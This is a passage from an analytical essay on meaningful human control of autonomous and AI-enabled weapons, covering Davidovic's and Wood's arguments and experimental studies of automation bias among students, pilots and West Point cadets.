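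The same point can be put as a formula. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let *c* and *f* again be the shares of wrong and sound recommendations that the officer refuses. If attacking a wrong target is *w* times as bad as sparing a right one, the officer is worth keeping when

*w* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the example, this holds if *w* is greater than 49 ÷ 15, or about 3.3. Tests can measure *e*, *c* and *f*, but *w* is a moral and legal judgement. On a ship under missile attack, sparing a right target could kill the crew, so *w* may be low, and the performance argument is strong. The argument is weaker for a strike on a truck parked in a town, because the army may get another chance at the truck but cannot undo a mistake.

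Davidovic compares a system that has a person in the loop with the same system without one, which is the right comparison for a commander to make. Because she does not set people against machines, she avoids the main objection that Bo (2025) raised against Heller in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Bo's doubts about the statistics are harder to answer. Davidovic gives no test results for CODE, TRACE or ship defences, so she shows that a person could make a weapon worse but not how often this happens.

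Even a weapon that clearly worked better alone would provide only one of the four goods that human control is supposed to secure. An army that removes the careful officer still needs someone to judge proportionality and someone to answer for mistakes. Davidovic therefore limits her conclusion to people who want a person in the loop "for safety's sake", though she believes that most people who want one do so for that reason.

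Some opponents of autonomous weapons could accept every figure in such a comparison and not change their minds. The political scientist Christian Enemark, in evidence to a committee of the British parliament (*Written Evidence (AIW0004)*), describes a debate in which one side generally promises ethically better outcomes and the other insists on human moral agency. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) take the second side in *Programmed to Obey*, arguing against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. The performance argument has no force against this position, because they do not treat better outcomes as decisive.

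An operator might also do harm at one of CODE's three points of human input and good at another. Confirming targets one by one might slow the swarm without catching errors, while a well-drawn box might keep it away from a village. Developers could test this by removing one point of input at a time. If the system did better without target confirmation, that would be a reason to remove the operator from that step, but not from the rest of the mission.

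### The object that looks like a school bus

The tuning argument begins with the sensible practice of testing a weapon like CODE with trained operators, because they are part of how it will work in the field. When the combination is not accurate or safe enough, the problem is often in how the operator and the machine interact, and the easiest fix for developers may be to change the operator's screen or training. Davidovic thinks this tuning should make us doubt how much control the operator has afterwards.

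She imagines a program that tells a ship's officers how likely it is that an object is a legitimate target. The program has learned from hundreds of thousands of images and identifies such targets better than people do. During tests, however, the operators keep distrusting it in certain scenes. In some, the target is next to something that only looks like a school bus, and in others, lights flash in the right-hand corner of the screen. The developers remove the information that seems to mislead the operators, who then rely on the program much more, and later checks show that they were right to. The operators now agree with the program because the developers changed what they see, although the scene and the program's judgement of it are the same as before.

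Of her two cues, only the flashing lights in the corner of the screen are irrelevant to the attack, and removing them takes away nothing the officer needs. The vehicle beside the target has no bearing on whether the target is a missile launcher, but it may determine how many children a strike would kill. In her example the vehicle is not a bus, but a display that hides all such objects would also hide a real bus. The developers could instead show a sharper picture, in which the officer can recognise a rusting lorry. Either change would increase agreement with the program during the tests, but only the sharper picture would leave the officer able to object when the vehicle really is a bus.

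Davidovic's reasoning also has a gap. She writes that developers will keep changing the system until the display maximises operators' compliance with the "right outcome", and concludes from this that the system makes it easier for operators to accept the machine's judgement. But the right outcome and the machine's judgement are the same only when the machine is right. If the tests contain enough cases in which it is wrong, a display that leads operators to agree with everything will score badly, and the developers will have a reason to change it.

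Whether the tests can reveal this depends on how the developers score them. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical program that makes 1,000 test recommendations, 200 of them wrong. The developers try two replacements for the original display.

| Display | Sound recommendations refused (of 800) | Wrong recommendations refused (of 200) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
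| Original | 240 | 140 | 700 |
| A | 40 | 150 | 910 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 810 |

Both new displays raise the number of correct decisions. With display A, operators trust the program more when it is right and still catch most of its errors, so their judgement has improved. With display B, they have almost stopped judging, since they get 810 decisions right and approving everything would have given 800. A developer who looked only at the last column might settle for either display.

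The ranking of the two displays can even reverse. If the program is wrong only 20 times in 1,000 and operators refuse the same shares as before, display A yields 946 correct decisions and display B about 958. A test with few machine errors therefore gives the higher score to the display that discourages judgement, and tests of a good program will have few errors. This is the strongest version of Davidovic's argument, although she does not put it in these terms.

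To tell whether a program improves operators' judgement or replaces it, testers would have to put known errors into the test and count refusals of sound and wrong recommendations separately. They could also show two groups of operators the same scene, with the program labelling an object a legitimate target for one group and harmless for the other. If the operators' answers depend on the label rather than the scene, the program has replaced their judgement. Some planted errors should be of a kind the developers did not anticipate when they designed the display, such as a real school bus in a place where earlier tests had only lookalikes. Even then, a good result would cover only the errors the testers had thought to plant.

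Davidovic offers no such measurements. The case she describes is hypothetical, and she gives no figures for her claim that algorithms in the field fail more often because of problems in how people and machines interact than for technical reasons.

Defenders of meaningful human control can also reply that she refutes a position they never held. Kozlovski writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) that the literature has converged on the idea that "mere" human control is not enough. Even determined critics of autonomous weapons share some of her doubts. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic credit him with a useful reminder that a human on the loop, often presented as a middle way, is no panacea.

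This reply is fair, but it doesn't refute the tuning argument. The officer in her example has time, training and an explanation of the output, and so meets most tests of meaningful control. But the officer has no way of knowing what the developers removed from the screen. A second source of information, which the ICRC lists among its conditions for effective control, would help, provided the same developers have not tuned it too.

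### One target, or everything in the area that fits

Campaigners worry most about weapons that select their own targets. Davidovic thinks the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile comes close to being such a weapon but isn't one, because an operator chooses the ship it attacks. The missile can change course to avoid threats and continue if it loses its link in the last moments before the attack. The Harpy drone does select its own targets, but it attacks only radars. Davidovic asks what would be wrong with a similar weapon that attacked enemy ships or enemy combatants.

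Davidovic's test case is a person in known enemy territory who wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and approaches a friendly base. An operator who sees all this is permitted to attack. She then supposes that the operator gives the same conditions to an autonomous system defending the base, and it attacks whoever meets them. Because the evidence is of the same type and quality in both cases, she is "not persuaded" that there is a moral difference. She thinks a person should confirm each target if that makes the system work better, but she sees no further moral reason to add one if it works as well without.

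The line between choosing a target and describing one is less sharp than campaigners suggest. An essay in the magazine Providence describes how American pilots use the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot picks out an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot has chosen a single target, but the missile still has to find it again. The essay concludes that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop.

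Her argument depends on the words "equally good". Suppose that at six in the morning an officer marks a valley for a weapon to search until eight. Patrols have reported no civilians there, only uniformed fighters with rocket launchers. At half past seven a man in enemy uniform walks towards the base, holding his launcher above his head to hand it over. He fits the description exactly, but the law protects him because he is surrendering. At six the officer had excellent evidence about the valley in general but none about this man.

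The duty to take precautions continues after somebody has marked the area, but if nobody is watching, nobody can notice the surrender and call off the attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a December 2025 version of the rolling text in the Geneva talks, which says that human judgement and control must ensure that both the "use and effects" of these weapons comply with the law, including the rule on precautions. In this example, the effects occur at half past seven, after the area was marked at six.

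Davidovic could answer that outdated evidence is not equally good, so the case falls outside her argument. That is correct, but her argument then applies mainly where circumstances change slowly or where the weapon can check the relevant facts itself. A warship on the open sea will still be a warship in an hour, and she mentions ships as a case with little collateral risk, but a person may surrender, be wounded or turn out to be carrying something else. Davidovic also gives the example, in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), of a man whom an algorithm takes for a combatant but who is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher.

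An autonomous weapon can also repeat a mistake before anyone notices it. If its target description wrongly fits crane trucks and there are ten in the area, it may attack all ten. An operator who approves targets one at a time may discover the error after the first attack and spare the other nine. Davidovic can accommodate this difference because it still concerns "what works better", but a test that measured accuracy on separate targets would not detect it.

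Other critics think the kind of target matters in itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that armed forces have generally used such weapons in tightly limited settings, against objects such as incoming missiles, vehicles and ships. It suggests that the ethical limit may lie at such uses, which would perhaps rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Davidovic would ask what moral reason supports this limit if accuracy is equal. The reason would have to be dignity or something like it, which her article does not examine closely.

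Davidovic writes that in some cases we should simply not use AI, such as in killer robots that use facial recognition. This exception is hard to reconcile with the marked-area argument, because a face is a very precise description of a target. She does not say whether she objects because facial recognition makes too many mistakes or for some other reason. If the problem is mistakes, the exception should disappear as the technology improves. Any other reason would mean that not every moral difference comes down to what works better.

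### Extending a commander's will, or giving it up

The philosopher Nathan Wood develops the case for marked areas much further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). He argues that armies can permissibly use weapons that nobody can redirect or stop after launch, as long as people control them beforehand. He opposes the demand for control over each "individual attack". ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* recounts how the campaign group Article 36 put that demand at the centre of the debate. Wood calls some versions of it a "ban in disguise". Those versions would also forbid the anti-missile systems that armies have used for decades and that few people oppose. He adds that in law an "attack" can be a larger operation made up of many strikes.

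He describes two ways to control a weapon beforehand. Operational constraints fix where, when and for how long the weapon may search, and what it carries. Targeting parameters fix what it may attack. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. The commander can also require matching readings from several sensors before the weapon attacks, or give it a list of markings that identify what it must not strike.

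Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people set the rules, and the firing loop, where the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. Throwing a grenade into a building is similar, since the soldier controls the throw but not where each fragment goes. Wood says commanders will probably need more extensive precautions as the distance or delay between launch and impact grows. This partly answers the problem of stale evidence, but the commander must still judge how long a description will remain true. A description may stop being true at harvest time, for instance, when some farmers work through the night.

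Wood's idea of control is thin, as he acknowledges. On his view, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is using it criminally. This makes it easy to say who is responsible, and Wood had already argued in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that somebody is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy. But a weapon can then be under meaningful human control and still kill farmers whom a careful commander would have protected. Control in this sense secures one of the four goods, a person to hold responsible, while lawful judgement depends on how well the commander uses that control. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

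On Wood's account, a weapon with nobody in the loop may be under better human control than a list of targets that somebody approves. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out what a competent user has decided, and a system "will-offloading" when it leads people to hand their decisions over to it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack in advance, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation is influenced by it when considering what to do. Wood concludes that such an officer may have no meaningful control, even though a person makes every decision to strike.

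Davidovic allows that good design and training can prevent this. For example, an army could have officers look at the evidence before they see the recommendation. The two classes also overlap in practice. A commander may mark an area for an autonomous weapon because a program at headquarters recommended it, and would then be extending a decision that the program had largely made.

### Asking what the person is for

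After the 2022 article, Davidovic turned from whether people should be in the loop to why anyone wants them there. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, she complains that calls for human control seldom state its purpose, although the purpose determines where the person should be and what they need to know. She distinguishes five purposes.

| Purpose | What it requires of human control |
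|---|---|
| Safety and precision | A person wherever tests show that one improves the results |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment, which need not be at the final step |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, a person as the last link before a death |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand the system well enough to challenge it |
| Institutional stability | Sometimes only the appearance of control, if it helps people trust the institution |

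The table shows why a single rule cannot serve every purpose. If an army wants a person in CODE for safety, and tests show that having that person confirm targets adds errors, it should remove the confirmation step. It may have to keep that step if its purpose is to respect the dignity of the people attacked. How much the system must explain to its user also depends on the purpose. For safety, the user may only need to know when not to trust the system. Someone who is to bear responsibility probably needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the target.

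The row on institutional stability is odd because her earlier article warned that the illusion of human control is dangerous. She says only that this purpose should shape the design where people have it, and does not endorse it. But an official who promises a human "always in the loop" may be pursuing this purpose, and an appearance of human control that reassures the public can hide the fact that the other four purposes are not being met.

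*Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, a short comment in Nature Machine Intelligence (Davidovic 2025), turned the list into a broader scheme. Policies should state the purpose of human involvement, its type, and its target, which here means the thing the policy governs, not an object of attack. A summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, where she is a senior researcher, quotes her as saying that effective governance is impossible unless all three are explicit (PRIO 2025). The types she lists in her 2026 paper include control, judgement, deliberation, and the preservation of a person's intent or values. The human-judgment standard in Directive 3000.09 specifies a type (judgement) and a target (the design of weapons), but no purpose. The scheme classifies the possibilities without ranking them, so two governments could specify all three and still disagree about which purpose should take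 priority when they conflict.

She has also worked on alternatives to control at the moment of attack. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic argue that states have a duty to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously for safety and reliability before deploying them.

In her 2026 paper, Davidovic applies the scheme to agents built on large language models, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. She expects armies to use them to combine intelligence from many sensors. Such an agent can decide which sensor to trust, how to interpret a commander's order in new circumstances, and when to ask a human. Davidovic writes that human judgement, however people define it, must at least form part of an ordinary explanation of why an attack turned out as it did. She gives the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene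 and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. We would explain the error by the police officer's omission, not the prosecutor's signature. A military officer who approves a strike on evidence that an agent has selected is in the prosecutor's position, and Davidovic calls that kind of sign-off "window dressing".

This seems to conflict with the marked-area argument, which held that distance from the final decision does not matter. The two are consistent if what matters is whose description picked out the target. A commander who marks an area and lists the features of an enemy soldier has supplied the description that determines who is killed. That is no longer true if an agent reinterprets the order and chooses the evidence, even if the commander is sitting at the screen. On this reading, a person who approves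 each target can be further from the decision than a commander who marked an area.

The comparison with the prosecutor is strongest if she had no way to learn about the video. Prosecutors can ask what else is in the file, and we would blame one who never did. An officer with access to the original images and time to open them could also check what was left out, and the officer's approval would then help to explain the strike. Davidovic considers a related proposal, that a human supervise the agent live, and replies that no human could follow so much processing without the help of another AI system. Her reply is persuasive for thousands of sensor feeds, but much less so for the three or four images behind a single recommended target. She also admits that there is no public evidence that her main example, the Lattice software made by the American company Anduril, uses a language-model agent.

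## How well people catch a machine's wrong recommendations

Davidovic's case against relying on an officer's approval uses imagined examples, but since the 1990s psychologists have tested how people handle a machine's mistakes. Most of their volunteers were students or members of the public, and only a few experiments involved pilots or future officers. The harm from a given error rate depends on how many recommendations an officer reviews and how many of them are wrong.

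### What a reviewer removes from the list

Suppose a program makes *N* recommendations, of which a share *e* is wrong. As in the earlier examples, the officer refuses a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. The approved list then contains

- *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets, and
- *N* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*) right ones.

If 10 per cent of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong, and an officer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, the officer would stop 30 wrong strikes but approve the other 70, along with 855 right ones. Of the 925 approved strikes, 7.6 per cent would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent without the check.

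Review multiplies the odds that a target on the list is wrong by (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *f*). This factor is about 0.74 here, and it is below 1 whenever *c* exceeds *f*. Cutting the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be hard, because the officer would have to catch about 91 of the 100 errors while still refusing 5 per cent of the right targets.

Checking also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 recommendations take a little over eight hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The shorter time is plausible, since early press reports from Gaza described reviews lasting only seconds, though their accuracy is disputed. If the longer check raised *c* from 30 to 80 per cent, the officer would approve 20 wrong targets instead of 70, and each mistaken strike avoided would take roughly three extra hours of checking. That seems a small amount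 of time if the strike would have killed a family, but an army can only spend it if it has enough officers and the targets stay where they are.

The officer's *c* also depends on the evidence available. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, 60 might come from images that would mislead almost anyone, such as a crane truck photographed from an angle that makes the crane look like a launch tube. The other 40 might come from clear images that the model misread. An officer who has only the model's images might catch 3 of the 60 and 28 of the 40, which makes *c* 31 per cent. With a second photograph from another angle, the same officer might catch 70 of the 100.

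Adding a second officer does not make up for the missing photograph. If two officers each caught 31 per cent of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 52 per cent. If both look at the same images, they catch about 42 per cent, because the second officer will probably misjudge the same crane as the first.

*c* may also fall as the program improves. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each recommendation meets an error every five minutes on average if one in ten is wrong, but only every hour and forty minutes if one in 200 is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate program may still lead to fewer mistaken strikes, since only 5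 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but then the safety comes from the program and the officer adds little to it.

### Students with a fallible computer and perfect gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters explained that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

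Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so the students could make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the same screen showed a correct gauge or map, so their *c* was about 35 per cent. Only one student refused all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

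An officer who approves a strike on the crane truck makes an error of commission. Failing to look for the clinic that is missing from the map is an error of omission. The formula above leaves out such omissions because it counts only the targets that the program nominated, so officers can have a low rate of wrong approvals and still miss many facts.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. Someone who looked only at those totals might not notice that the students with the aid had become much worse at handling its failures. Developers who tune a display by its total score could miss the same kind of problem.

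The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Doubting a machine in general is evidently not enough to make people check it when it is wrong. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for part of the task made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

The joystick demanded constant attention, which made it easier to fail the experiment. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An officer who only reviews targets might therefore do better than the students, but might not if he or she is also answering the radio and writing up the previous strike.

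Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that a real fire would show up on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

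In a 1998 study of airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who tells an inquiry that a second image confirmed the launcher may therefore sincerely believe it and still be wrong. A record of which images the officer opened would be better evidence.

### Random advice about whom to kill

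Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people in a simulated drone war rather than a cockpit. In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

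The robot introduced itself as fallible, but the participants did not know that its advice was random. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the second online.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers still right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
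| Decisions on firing that went the robot's way when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. This can happen when people who are usually right give in to random contradictions. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time and always gives in will be right in only 35 per cent of the rounds where they are contradicted.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers 65 per cent of the time when the machine displayed its verdict in a text box, and 68 per cent of the time when it was a talking humanoid. People's initial confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which is the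 safer tendency.

These figures probably overstate how often a careful officer would give in. Once the symbol had gone, participants could check the robot only against their memory of a brief glimpse. An officer who can reopen the original images has a better chance of resisting. On the other hand, participants had some reason to become suspicious, because the robot disagreed with them half the time, and a competent partner would not so often contradict someone who is mostly right.

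Holbrook and colleagues did not tell participants whether their decisions had been correct. This is realistic, because an officer may learn only weeks later, if ever, who was in a targeted truck. But the researchers stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure and was not particularly stressful, and they want it repeated with soldiers and police.

### Identifying aircraft, from the public to West Point

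The largest of these experiments gave people slightly more information. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz also oversaw the last revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing.

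People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answering both questions in the AI quiz correctly.

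Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake either. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has nothing to lose by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of who fails to catch its errors.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where Samotin works. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. For the main analysis, they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

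When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. (The study's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, divide the errors by all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.) The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

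Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent right against 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference in the test itself remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But the cadets were still not a random sample, because the academy had selected them and fewer than half of those invited took part. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when many more people had seen a chatbot make things up. The researchers argue that the delay does not matter because the task had not changed.

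The test counted changes of mind, so the 8.3 per cent apparently excludes rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. An officer who makes the same mistake as a targeting program will approve the strike. The result therefore also does not show that cadets would refuse 92 per cent of a program's wrong recommendations.

### Refusing good advice

People can also err by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This appears to have been by far the more common error in the West Point study. The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

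The study describes these figures as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to cover nearly all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the cadet was right from the start and the algorithm agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The study counts as a rejection any case in which the advice was right and the answer did not change. If the 44.4 per cent was calculated this way, much of it is agreement, and the published figures do not show how often cadets refused good advice.

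The harm from algorithm aversion depends on what the machine recommended. In the earlier examples, an officer who refused a sound recommendation left a launcher intact, but rejecting a correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training officers to distrust every output would do nothing to prevent a disaster like this one.

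People seem to be most suspicious of machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another thought the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. None of the participants advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly.

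These were participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and the pilots who shut down their engines had also given a sensible account. The distrust may also protect less than it seems to, because an officer could reject a program's opinion that three civilian deaths are acceptable while taking its estimate of three deaths for granted. The officer would then be judging proportionality independently, but using a number that nobody had checked.

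### Whether the pair beats the program alone

Davidovic argued that some weapons work worse with a person in the loop. No experiment in this literature tests her examples, but many compare people alone, programs alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, with 370 separate comparisons. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as an officer does with a decision-support system.

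They measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people and programs together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. On tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as enemy or civilian, the shortfall was 0.27.

The average hides a more useful pattern, which one set of experiments with the same AI accuracy illustrates.

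| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding people to the program made results worse on the hotel reviews but much better on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the program, and the wider data fit this explanation. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

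This makes the analyst's own skill at reading images very important in a targeting cell. It is also a problem for the human-in-the-loop ideal, because the more a program outperforms its reviewers, the less likely they are to know when it has failed. This gives some support to Davidovic's performance argument, at least for tasks that the program clearly does better than its reviewers.

The support is limited, however, because accuracy scores usually don't account for how much worse it is to attack a wrong target than to spare a right one. The experiments also varied widely in task and result, so the average is weak evidence about any particular system.

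Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work in October 2026 with experiments on generative AI, which includes chatbots. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that this light review may have let errors through.

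### Training, explanations and a forced pause

Skitka's report to NASA describes a test of some of the remedies meant to make reviewers more alert. This time 144 students used the simulator, alone or in pairs, and the aid again gave six wrong instructions. Researchers told one group that they could check the aid, told a second that they must check it, and taught a third about automation bias and how to avoid it. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

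Training about the bias therefore raised *c* from about 36 to 57 per cent. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, that would reduce the wrong approvals from 64 to 43. This is a worthwhile gain from a short briefing, but more than two-fifths of the errors would remain on the list. Errors of omission did not fall. A general order to verify made no clear difference, and neither did the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction.

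A second crew member made no difference either. But the experimenters also gave the co-pilots multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a second officer whose only job is to check the first. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

Making officers answer for the result, for instance by recording their names in a log, may not make them check a machine's recommendations more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check things.

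Explanations are a popular remedy because they are supposed to show why a program chose a target. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. They call this finding exploratory because the two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways. As with a tuned display, a higher score doesn't prove that people caught more errors.

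Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The label "Launcher, 93 per cent" is too simple an explanation. Showing an older photograph of the same truck beside it would at least give the officer something to compare.

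Another idea is to slow people down. Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They did not test either measure, but rely on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust in AI among people planning healthy meals. It is unclear whether a pause would help an officer who has no second source to consult during it. The pause would also cause delay, since one extra minute for each of 1,000 recommendations adds almost 17 hours.

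Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the program's. The experiments on drone strikes and aircraft cannot show whether this helps, because everyone in them decided first and no group saw the advice from the start. They do show that deciding first isn't enough, since most of Holbrook's participants committed to an answer and then abandoned it when the robot gave a different one. But a record of first answers would let an army see how often the program changed an officer's mind and, once it knew the truth about the target, whether the change was for the better.

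The first judgement may also be less independent than it looks. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and showed no sign of improvement over the following rounds. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent a year with a program that mistakes crane trucks for launchers might make the same mistake unaided, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

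### From students to trained crews

Trained crews have clear advantages over the volunteers in these studies. They know what a launcher looks like, and the bird experiment suggests that people who are good at a task benefit more from a fallible program. The West Point results suggest the same. But expertise did not stop professional pilots from shutting down a healthy engine, so an officer's training may not remove the problem.

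Cadets are also not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. They also warn that if an army's standard procedures require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, even an officer with perfectly calibrated judgement will approve bad targets, a problem that no test of individuals can detect. Participants in these experiments had no superior who wanted the list cleared by evening, and they did not have to justify each refusal. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about freedom to refuse, one of the four conditions for effective control.

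The percentages are a poor guide to other tasks. The students refused about a third of the wrong instructions while steering with a joystick, and would have refused a different share in another task. The direction of the effects is a safer guide. People catch fewer errors when they are busy, when they are unsure of themselves and when they have nothing to check the machine against, and a general reminder to be careful does little to change this.

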